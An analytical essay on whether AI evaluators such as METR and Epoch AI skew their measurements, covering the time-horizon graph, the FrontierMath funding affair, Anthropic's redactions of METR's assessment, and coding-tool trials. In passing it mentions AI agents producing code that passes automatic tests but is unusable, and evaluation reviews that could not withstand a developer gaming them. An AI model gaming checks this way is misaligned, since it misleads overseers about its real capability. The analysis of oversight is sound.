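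The graph's fame might also make METR reluctant to give it up. A replacement would start with no audience, and changing the method would lead people to ask whether the famous version was wrong. An organisation protecting its reputation would therefore revise late, keep the old name, and prefer changes that preserve the original message.

METR first revised the graph only ten months after publishing it, and revised it again ten months later. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete, and METR was already saying much the same about its tests. In November, Kinniment and colleagues mentioned the difficulty of measurement in the title of their update.

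The direction of the revisions is less reassuring. METR kept the name "time horizon" both times, and neither revision slowed the headline trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the January version implied tenfold growth a year, or a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A doubling time of seven months implies only 3.3-fold growth a year. AI progress may well have sped up, in which case an unbiased group would also have reported a steeper trend. The revisions therefore show that fame does not prevent METR from changing its metric, but not whether METR would be equally quick to make a change that slowed the trend.

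The November update also included results unflattering to AI. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own staff, who could easily have been generous, judged none of the designs useful. The staff did record improvement, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

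METR's approach to publicity is similarly mixed. Its February 2026 progress report has a section for highlighted media, which is consistent with wanting attention. But METR chose to highlight an MIT Technology Review article about common misunderstandings of the time horizon, and described the article as "particularly nuanced".

### The graph as a target

Some people in AI safety worry instead that the graph speeds up the progress it measures. They compare it with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. In 2000 Moore said the law had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip companies accepted the curve as the normal rate of progress and invested enough to keep up with it, because any company that fell behind would lose to its rivals.

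In 2026 a researcher who had made one of METR's test tasks argued that the time horizon works in the same way. The researcher gave Sequoia's essay as a leading example, arguing that when a famous venture firm recommends a graph as a reason to invest, it is hard for the graph's safety benefits to make up for that. The researcher had become less proud of having worked on such tests, but still admired most of METR's other work. A contributor to *What's the deal with evals* also complained that every new chart encourages AI companies to raise the number.

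A METR researcher, speaking personally, accepted that publicity for the time horizon creates some hype but thought the benefits were much larger. The researcher argued that the public had more to learn from the graph than AI companies did, because the companies already believed that AI could soon help build its own successors and the public did not. If the graph were mainly driving investment, the researcher would expect companies to ask METR how to improve their agents and to plan to reach a given horizon by a given date, but saw no sign of this. METR had also declined to colour the points by company or publish a leaderboard, two easy ways to get more attention. Someone at an AI company added that the company cared about long tasks for reasons unrelated to METR's benchmark.

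Roose's report of companies competing over scores seems to conflict with that last reply. But the Moore's law effect can't explain most of the original trend, because nearly all the models on METR's graph were already out when METR published it in March 2025. The graph could have influenced only later models, so the argument is relevant to the recent acceleration but not to the first six years.

AI companies can also inflate the trend without aiming at METR's graph. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that many of METR's longer tasks involved cybersecurity and machine learning, which OpenAI openly targets in training. At the time, METR had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the newest models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Companies train on these kinds of tasks for commercial reasons, and the post did not claim that they were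 trying to improve their METR scores.

In that case METR could measure its own tasks accurately and still forecast progress that is too fast for other kinds of work. The error would come from a flaw in what the metric represents, and it could occur even if nobody at METR wanted a steep trend.

### How an interest could affect the numbers

Supposing that mission and publicity do affect the published trends, there are four likely routes, and each would leave different evidence.

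A group that wanted a steep trend could choose to measure the fields where AI improves fastest and be slow to add others. Comparing doubling times in the fields it chose with those in the fields it left out would test for this. Comparing only the length of the tasks AI can do in each field is not enough, because the tasks can be short in one field but lengthening just as quickly. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that updating its tasks had highlighted the importance of defining which tasks it wants to measure.

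Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that METR's metric is badly misleading. He compared horizons extrapolated from it with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about real work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Although his criticism is as severe as any in this debate, Naam explicitly rejected motive as the explanation. He called the people at METR honest and blamed the need for tasks that a computer can mark, which excludes messy work.

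Bias could also enter through the choice of headline figure. A group seeking attention would lead with the most striking figure it could defend, so it would promote the recent trend when progress speeds up and return to the long-run average when progress slows. So far METR has faced only a speed-up, which an honest group would also want to report. Its choice of trend will therefore be more revealing if progress slows.

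A group could also leave dull results unpublished, for example by testing a model without reporting its score, or by announcing a project and never finishing it. Outsiders can find these gaps only if they know which tests the group started, so a public list of planned tests would help. METR's trial of coding tools counts against the suspicion that groups hold back such results, since its result was surprising but did not help a story of rapid progress.

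Selective publication among similar estimates would have a fairly small effect on METR's trend. Its original 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, implies a standard error of about 19 days. Suppose a group made five independent estimates of that quality and published only the fastest. The most extreme of five draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.16 standard deviations from the mean, so the published figure would be about

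1.16 × 19 ≈ 22 days

too short, or roughly a tenth. Switching from the long-run trend to the recent one changes the figure from about seven months to three or four. A critic looking for distortion should therefore pay more attention to the choice of period than to missing repeats of the same measurement.

Finally, a group could hire people who already agree with it. 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education channel, described METR's staff on a recruiting page as "united by a deep care for AI safety". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a building with other AI safety groups, and the AI Futures Project is one floor up.

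Like-minded staff could bias results without preferring false ones, simply by checking surprising results more carefully than expected ones. Outsiders who redid the analysis would then usually get a slower trend. Sympathetic readers could miss the same mistakes. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin accused experts of accepting flawed research that lends "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". However, METR's staff do not all agree about the future. When Roose asked its research leaders how likely it was that AI would begin rapidly improving itself in 2026, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%.

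### The sceptics' stake

Prominent sceptics have reputations to protect as well. Marcus wrote that his view "has always been" that forecasts of imminent AGI were far off the mark. A writer known for that position would lose standing if AI kept improving at METR's rate, just as Barnes would if it stalled. Confident titles also help newsletters attract readers, and a post calling a famous chart wrong will probably attract more readers than a post calling it roughly right.

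Sceptics can select evidence in the same ways. They can choose which failures to discuss, lead with the funniest one, and stop mentioning a test once models pass it. In the summer of 2025 Marcus listed failures at counting letters, telling the time and following the rules of chess, and he noted that a $55 Atari console could beat a language model at chess. One could check such a list for bias by saving it and seeing, a year later, whether its author reports the items that no longer hold.

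One of Marcus's items looks weaker now. He saw no evidence that AI could outcompete scientists and technologists except in menial work, such as autocomplete for coding. By November 2026, METR had concluded that AI was probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, perhaps by a factor of two.

Forecasts can also be too safe to damage a reputation. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus was "absolutely sure" that time horizons would not keep doubling until they reached 580 times the age of the universe. People who take the graph seriously can agree with that. He made a riskier prediction in 2025, when he said it "beggars belief" that all of the problems on his list would be solved within 24 to 36 months, which sets a deadline between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The terms still favour him, because a single unsolved problem would make him right.

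METR's trial of coding tools found that they slowed programmers down by 19%, and sceptics cited this as proof that the coding boom was mostly hype. In a follow-up published in early 2026, METR estimated that the tools now probably made programmers about 20% faster. Anyone who trusted METR's methods enough to cite the first result should give the second similar prominence, unless they can point to a relevant difference between the studies.

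Some sceptics do publicly admit that they have changed their minds. One mocked the excitement about METR's paper in a 2025 post called *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*. The post is still online under that title, with the note "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" at the top.

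## The argument that dependence on AI companies distorts measurement

AI companies pay for some of the tests that measure their models, and they decide who may examine models they have not released. Critics argue that groups that depend on this money and access will skew their results to please the companies. Most of the evidence comes from two cases. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, kept its role private, and then set a record on the benchmark. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic from the inside, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

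### The FrontierMath affair

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch AI could test any company's models on OpenAI's 300 problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

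Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI published the price of the benchmark. An outsider used Epoch AI's job adverts to guess that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that guess is right and OpenAI covered the whole cost, OpenAI paid about a tenth to a half of the $4.1 million that Epoch AI's main donor gave in April 2024.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI gave permission only shortly before announcing its o3 model in December. Epoch AI therefore launched the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI.

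More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark. Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI company was paying, without naming the company, and had told others nothing about the funding. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its contract allowed it to tell every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a public complaint described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

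On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark, without mentioning there that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions.

A contractor who had worked for Epoch AI made the complaint. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that it should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Gary Marcus directed his anger at OpenAI. Marcus wanted to know whether the company had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly, and said that nobody should take it seriously if it would not explain. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about training when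 the article appeared.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but the promise was only verbal. Critics pointed out that OpenAI could benefit even if it kept the promise. A company can run dozens of small experimental models on a benchmark and keep whichever training method scores best. After many rounds, it has selected methods that suit those problems without training any model on the answers. OpenAI's rivals could not do this with FrontierMath because they did not have the problems.

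Epoch AI responded by publishing the terms of ownership and access, contacting the mathematicians individually, and promising to tell future contributors about industry funding before they agreed to take part. It also described a holdout set of 50 problems. OpenAI would get the problem statements but not the solutions, so Epoch AI could test OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions no AI company had.

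The holdout set was still unfinished when o3 set its record. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. By then OpenAI had commissioned a further batch of harder problems.

### Did OpenAI's access inflate its scores?

The affair proves that Epoch AI failed to disclose its sponsorship properly. It signed a contract that let a sponsor decide when the public would learn of the sponsorship, and it told its contributors less than the contract allowed. This failure doesn't establish that the scores were wrong, and the evidence mostly suggests they were sound.

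When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test and got a score of about 10%, well under half of what OpenAI had announced. Memorised answers would not explain the gap, because OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch AI's test, and a model that had memorised them should have done well on it. Epoch AI suggested that the gap might come from OpenAI giving the model more computing time or better supporting software, or from its use of an older version of the benchmark, with 180 problems instead of 290. OpenAI also said that it had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use.

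The gap still matters to anyone drawing a trend. The best score rose from 2% to 25% by OpenAI's figure, but to 10% by Epoch AI's figure for the model that customers could use. If there was any exaggeration, it came from OpenAI, and Epoch AI published the lower number even though OpenAI was a paying client.

A more direct test came in January 2026, when Epoch AI ran a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, on 48 problems from FrontierMath's hardest tier. The model solved five of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had (18%) and ten of the 20 whose solutions OpenAI did not have (50%). If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model should have scored higher on the 28 problems than on the 20. However, the 20 problems may have been easier, and the result doesn't show whether OpenAI trained o3, a different model, on the solutions.

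Tests of this kind can catch only large effects. Suppose a company has the solutions to 250 problems and lacks them for 50, and its model would honestly score 25% on both groups. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067,

or nearly seven percentage points. The gap would have to reach about 13 points before anyone could confidently call it more than luck. Wholesale memorisation would probably show up. A five-point boost from choosing training methods on the visible problems would not, although it would account for a sixth of a score of 30%.

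Epoch AI's corrections in June 2026 showed that much of FrontierMath had been faulty, but this is little evidence of favouritism. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit when the answer key is wrong, so such mistakes would usually have lowered scores.

However, the faulty answers could help detect leaks. A model that has memorised the answer key will often repeat its errors, which a model that works the problems out will seldom do. If Epoch AI published how often each company's models had matched the answers it later corrected, outsiders could check whether OpenAI's models did so more than Google's.

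A client relationship can also skew a test even when everyone acts in good faith and nobody leaks anything. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) studied companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. They simulated two such companies, with GPT-4o as the expert staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the staff of the other. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then both judged the two trained models on 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 407 times, while Claude preferred that model only 314 times. The judges had no privileged information to pass on, but they favored answers that resembled their own.

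Epoch AI is less exposed to this problem because a computer program marks FrontierMath answers, so a grader's preferences can't affect the scores. People still choose which problems to include, and a sponsor that contributes technical expertise could unintentionally influence that choice. The experiment also used language models in place of people, and language models are known to favour their own writing, so the effect may not be the same size in human experts.

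### Dependence on voluntary access

METR depends on AI companies for access rather than fees. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

Chan also blamed this dependence for short testing periods and limited access. Some testers told Axios that they used to get weeks with a new model and now get days. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. A tester who runs out of time has probably not seen the model's best performance, so these restrictions tend to make models look less capable than they are.

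METR was unusually frank in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 about what it conceded to keep its access. Besides the silent exits, the high bar for contesting redactions and the omitted unflattering claims, METR disclosed that it had not designed the exercise to hold companies robustly to account. It told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. The companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and the report did not mark the removals.

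The companies saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto it. METR stood by its conclusions and made only small edits that week, to correct details or add information. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval before publishing anything.

That is a fair defence of the claims METR published, but it doesn't show whether the report as a whole was too favourable to the companies. Suppose METR cut weak claims when they were unflattering and kept equally weak claims that made the companies look good. Each cut would be justified, but the report would still favour the companies. METR could check for this by comparing the evidence for the unflattering claims it cut with the evidence for the flattering ones it kept. Nobody else could, because only METR has a list of the cut claims.

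A similar problem arises if a company can withdraw from an assessment without the public knowing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all appear in the report, but outsiders can't know whether a fifth company started and then left. A company with something to hide would have the most reason to leave, so published assessments would tend to cover companies with less to hide.

Beneath METR's announcement, one reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". Companies have since come to need evaluators somewhat more. In September 2026 several signed a White House accord and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they can still choose which ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. It also named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy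 Accenture as other evaluators, so Anthropic would have alternatives if METR became troublesome.

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic when Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and that about 35 people cannot keep watch over a company of thousands. He also rejects the distinction between money and tokens. Tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so in his view an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts tokens is still taking something of value from the company it evaluates.

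Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether METR meets that standard despite its free tokens depends partly on how much they are worth and how easily METR could replace them. METR is still in a better position than an evaluator paid a fee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it but would prefer pooled or government funding.

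Refusing access altogether would make METR more independent but less informed. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also think the companies' own monitoring would be a far more reliable guide to how much AI is automating AI research than outsiders' inferences from indirect signs. A group with no ties to the companies might therefore have little to measure on that question.

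METR's time horizon is much less exposed to this problem than its risk assessments are, because METR can buy access to a public model like any other customer. An offended company would struggle to prevent that measurement, but it could easily stop METR from investigating its internal data.

### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

The clearest example of a company's control over evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR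 used mostly to analyse the data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

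METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

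When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement artefact.

A reader with only the public evidence could therefore believe in a large acceleration or a very small one. To settle on a factor of two, the reader has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR as implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. METR was more guarded, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

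Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since details of how a leading company trains its models would help competitors. But Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting evidence it found embarrassing, and outsiders can get only a limited idea from METR's table of which kind of information was removed. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with allowing the investigation at all, and wanted Congress to see the full report.

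Prior belief is a less likely source of bias here than it might seem. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and was surprised by what it found. If the team checked unwelcome or unexpected results harder than expected ones, it would have checked the high estimate harder.

### Criticism that METR published anyway

Some of METR's published work on Anthropic is critical, which suggests that its need for access has not kept it from criticizing the company. For example, alongside the November assessment, METR published a review of Anthropic's public statements in August about AI's effect on its research.

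Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

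The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic's safety policy set the cutoff for a dramatic acceleration at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

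An earlier review was harsher about Anthropic's methods. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6, and relied partly on their answers to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. When Anthropic prepared a revised report, METR published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use its review of the original.

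These reviews are strong evidence against the claim that evaluators stay silent in exchange for access. They do not rule out the weaker claim that access makes evaluators defer to the company's conclusions. In both cases METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low, which is the part a company would most want to quote. METR may have been deferring to Anthropic, or the risk may really have been low. METR's own tests give outsiders some grounds to judge the earlier case, but the redactions leave them with less evidence in the later one.

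A company acting in bad faith would be harder to catch, because METR can criticise only what it sees, and the company could control that. After reviewing another Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR admitted that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### Which way the pressure pushes

An AI company usually wants its models to score highly, but it has a reason to want a low score when a high one would trigger expensive safety measures. It can therefore want opposite results from two tests of the same ability.

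Anthropic's figure for its research speed-up is a good example. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity. She concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in its securities filing that it might cross the threshold imminently, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said that it had crossed it, based on what it expected from future models.

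So in August Anthropic had a reason to prefer a figure below two, but it also had reasons to prefer a high one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. A higher figure would support that argument and might also impress people thinking of buying the company's shares. Knowing that METR depended on Anthropic would therefore not have been enough to predict whether METR would err high or low.

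The direction is clearer for the best-known trends, where any pressure on scores is probably upwards. A company does not have to do anything just because its model gets a high time horizon or FrontierMath score, so companies have little reason to want low scores. As Leicht argued, they can profit even from alarming findings.

Inflated scores make the trend steeper only if the inflation grows over time. Suppose METR reported a seven-month doubling time over six years, having measured the earliest model correctly and overstated the latest by 50%. The reported trend would contain 72/7 ≈ 10.3 doublings, of which log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.6 would be false. The true doubling time would be

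72 / (10.3 − 0.6) ≈ 7.4 months.

Even a large bias in the companies' favour would hardly matter over so long a period, but it would matter more over a single year. A reported doubling time of 3.6 months implies 3.3 doublings in a year. If bias accounted for 0.6 of them, the true doubling time would be about 4.4 months. Company influence is therefore a more serious worry for claims about the recent acceleration than for the long-run trend, though it would have to be very large to explain the whole difference between doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months.

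### What sponsorship does in medicine

Nobody has compared enough AI evaluations to establish how often a company's involvement changes the result. Medical researchers have long made such comparisons, because drug and device makers pay for many trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which combines the results of medical studies, included 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with others.

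Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. The reviewers had only four papers to combine on harmful side effects, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show a difference in either direction.

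The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on standard checks of quality, and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Sloppy methods therefore did not explain the pattern. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A sponsor can also get a favourable result by comparing its drug with a weak rival, choosing a convenient measure of success, or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Standard quality checks can miss all of these discretionary choices, which are much like choosing the tasks in a benchmark or the years in a trend line.

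Even within medicine, some of the difference these ratios show may reflect good selection rather than bias, because companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. The ratios also measure how often results were favourable, not how much sponsorship changed the measured effect, so they cannot be used to estimate by how many days, if at all, METR's doubling time is too short.

FrontierMath is the closest match in AI to a drug trial sponsored by the drug's maker. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owned its contents and controlled when the public learned of its role. The medical evidence is a good reason to be suspicious of a score that a sponsor reports on its own benchmark, and Epoch AI's much lower result for o3 shows why readers should wait for an independent test.

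METR's assessment of Anthropic partly resembles sponsored medical research. Anthropic paid METR no fee, and payment is the main thing the Cochrane reviewers studied. But Anthropic owned the data and decided which evidence outsiders could see, and medical sponsors can also influence the published record by controlling evidence. The medical findings don't show how much of the bias would remain if sponsors kept that control but stopped paying.

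The comparison with company-funded drug trials applies least well to the time horizon. METR chooses the tasks, runs the models and publishes the analysis, and it compares models from many competing companies. The free tokens it receives are like pills a drug company donates to an independent trial, which is a milder form of support than paying for the trial and owning its data.

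## The argument that these groups have reason to be accurate

METR and Epoch AI have only their measurements to offer, whereas a drug company that exaggerates its trial results still has a drug to sell. Those measurements are worthless to a donor, government or AI company that does not believe them. The argument for trusting the two groups is that exaggeration would hurt them more than it could help, and that they keep publishing results that do not suit their mission, donors or earlier work.

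### What exaggeration would cost

A steep trend is risky to fake because readers can check it within a year or two. Suppose AI capability doubles every 14 months but a group reports that it doubles every seven. Over the next two years, the group's trend line would rise by a factor of 2^(24/7) ≈ 10.8, while the models improved by a factor of only 2^(24/14) ≈ 3.3. Readers would see each new model land further below the line. (Recent models have instead landed above METR's original line.) Outsiders have also reanalyzed METR's time horizon data, and anyone who caught METR inventing results would get plenty of attention.

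The weakness in this argument is that METR also measures the new models. If its tasks come from the kind of work where AI improves fastest, the new results will fit the forecast even if AI is improving more slowly at everything else. Fear of exposure gives the group a good reason not to invent numbers, but it does much less to correct a choice of tasks that looks reasonable and that the group repeats every year.

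### The trial of AI coding tools

The best evidence that these groups have reason to be accurate is a result that METR did not expect. In July 2025, four months after publishing its famous graph, METR reported a randomised trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour.

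The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they had defined each task before the toss, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

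Becker and colleagues divided the average time with AI by the average time without it and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

The team then looked for ways the result could be wrong. They labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, finding evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. They could not fully rule out a quirk of the experiment but thought it unlikely to be the main cause. They also warned that the result might not hold for other settings or later models.

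The slowdown was awkward for METR, which had recently reported that AI agents could do software tasks that take people an hour. In August, METR's *Research Update* (2025) offered a partial explanation. Agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because it lacked tests or was badly formatted or written. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate what agents can do in practice. METR also scores its time horizon tasks automatically, so this conclusion cast doubt on how well its own best-known results apply outside the test.

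### How METR chose the headline

Organisations seldom publish how they picked a headline, but METR did in an August 2025 post on scientific communication. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and that humanity was unprepared, and they worried that readers would take the reported slowdown to mean AI tools were useless.

METR considered a softer title for the main chart, "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The gap between what developers believed and what happened was statistically stronger than the slowdown, whose confidence interval nearly reached zero, and it seemed more likely to hold in other settings. METR still kept the slowdown in the title because it trusted its measurement and reasoned that, if its staff were overestimating AI, playing down the result would mislead people. The slowdown was also in tension with METR's time horizon metric, which was a further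 reason to report it clearly.

This is METR's own account, written after the event, but it openly describes a choice in which METR had both an interest and discretion, and METR chose against its researchers' beliefs. However, METR also chose the more newsworthy title. "AI slows down developers" is a better story than "developers overestimate speedup", and METR expected people to share the chart widely. Any desire for publicity would have favoured the blunt title, even though METR's mission favoured the softer one. With the time horizon, mission and publicity both favour a steep trend. The episode is therefore good evidence that METR can resist its beliefs, but poor evidence of what it does when belief and publicity favour the same result.

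In the same post, METR expressed regret about parts of its earlier announcement of the time horizon. Many readers had thought the time horizon applied to all tasks, although METR was comfortable making claims only about software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in places such as the earlier blog post.

METR put careful caveats in the title and subtitle of an unwelcome chart after putting too few in the announcement of a welcome one. A biased group would do the same. METR says it learned from the first experience, and the dates are consistent with that. Later announcements of fast progress are a better test, because a group that had learned would qualify those too. The title Kinniment and colleagues chose in November 2026 gives METR's explanation some support, because it mentions both rapid improvement and growing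 difficulty of measurement, although "harder to measure" can also sound like a warning.

### The follow-up that METR did not trust

METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It cut the pay to $50 an hour. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

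METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit of AI. More developers now refused to do half their work without it, so the study lost some of the people who expected most from the tools. The lower pay probably made this worse. Among developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One held back any task that would take 20 hours without AI but that AI could finish in two.

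Suppose AI halves the time for two of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other eight. The true saving is 10%. If the developer holds back those two tasks, the study will show no saving.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR decided to change the design. It listed options including shorter, more intensive experiments (perhaps with higher pay), giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work only with AI or only without it. It released the data from both studies.

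A group eager to show rapid progress could have announced that AI had gone from slowing developers by 19% to speeding them up by 18% in under a year, but METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's correction does move the result towards what its staff already believed, but the developers' own statements support it. The same problem may have affected the original trial, since one participant wrote online about keeping important or daunting tasks out of it to avoid doing them without AI. If others did the same, the 19% slowdown METR published was too pessimistic about AI.

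### Other unwelcome results

METR has since published more findings that make AI look less useful. In March 2026, it had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project's code, review 296 changes written by AI models (METR, 2026). The changes were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that marks code with automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so METR scaled the AI results to account for their strictness. Even after this scaling, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

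The study also found that scores given by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from the automatic tests. If the same were true of the time horizon, METR's trend would overstate how fast AI is improving at real work. METR rightly called this finding shaky. The standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. METR used another group's data to question a popular benchmark, since the model runs came from Epoch AI's public collection.

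METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any subgroup. METR weakly favoured the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and had adjusted for people's tendency to overestimate. They may also do different work. Still, staff determined to make AI look powerful would be unlikely to give the lowest answers in a survey where nobody could check them.

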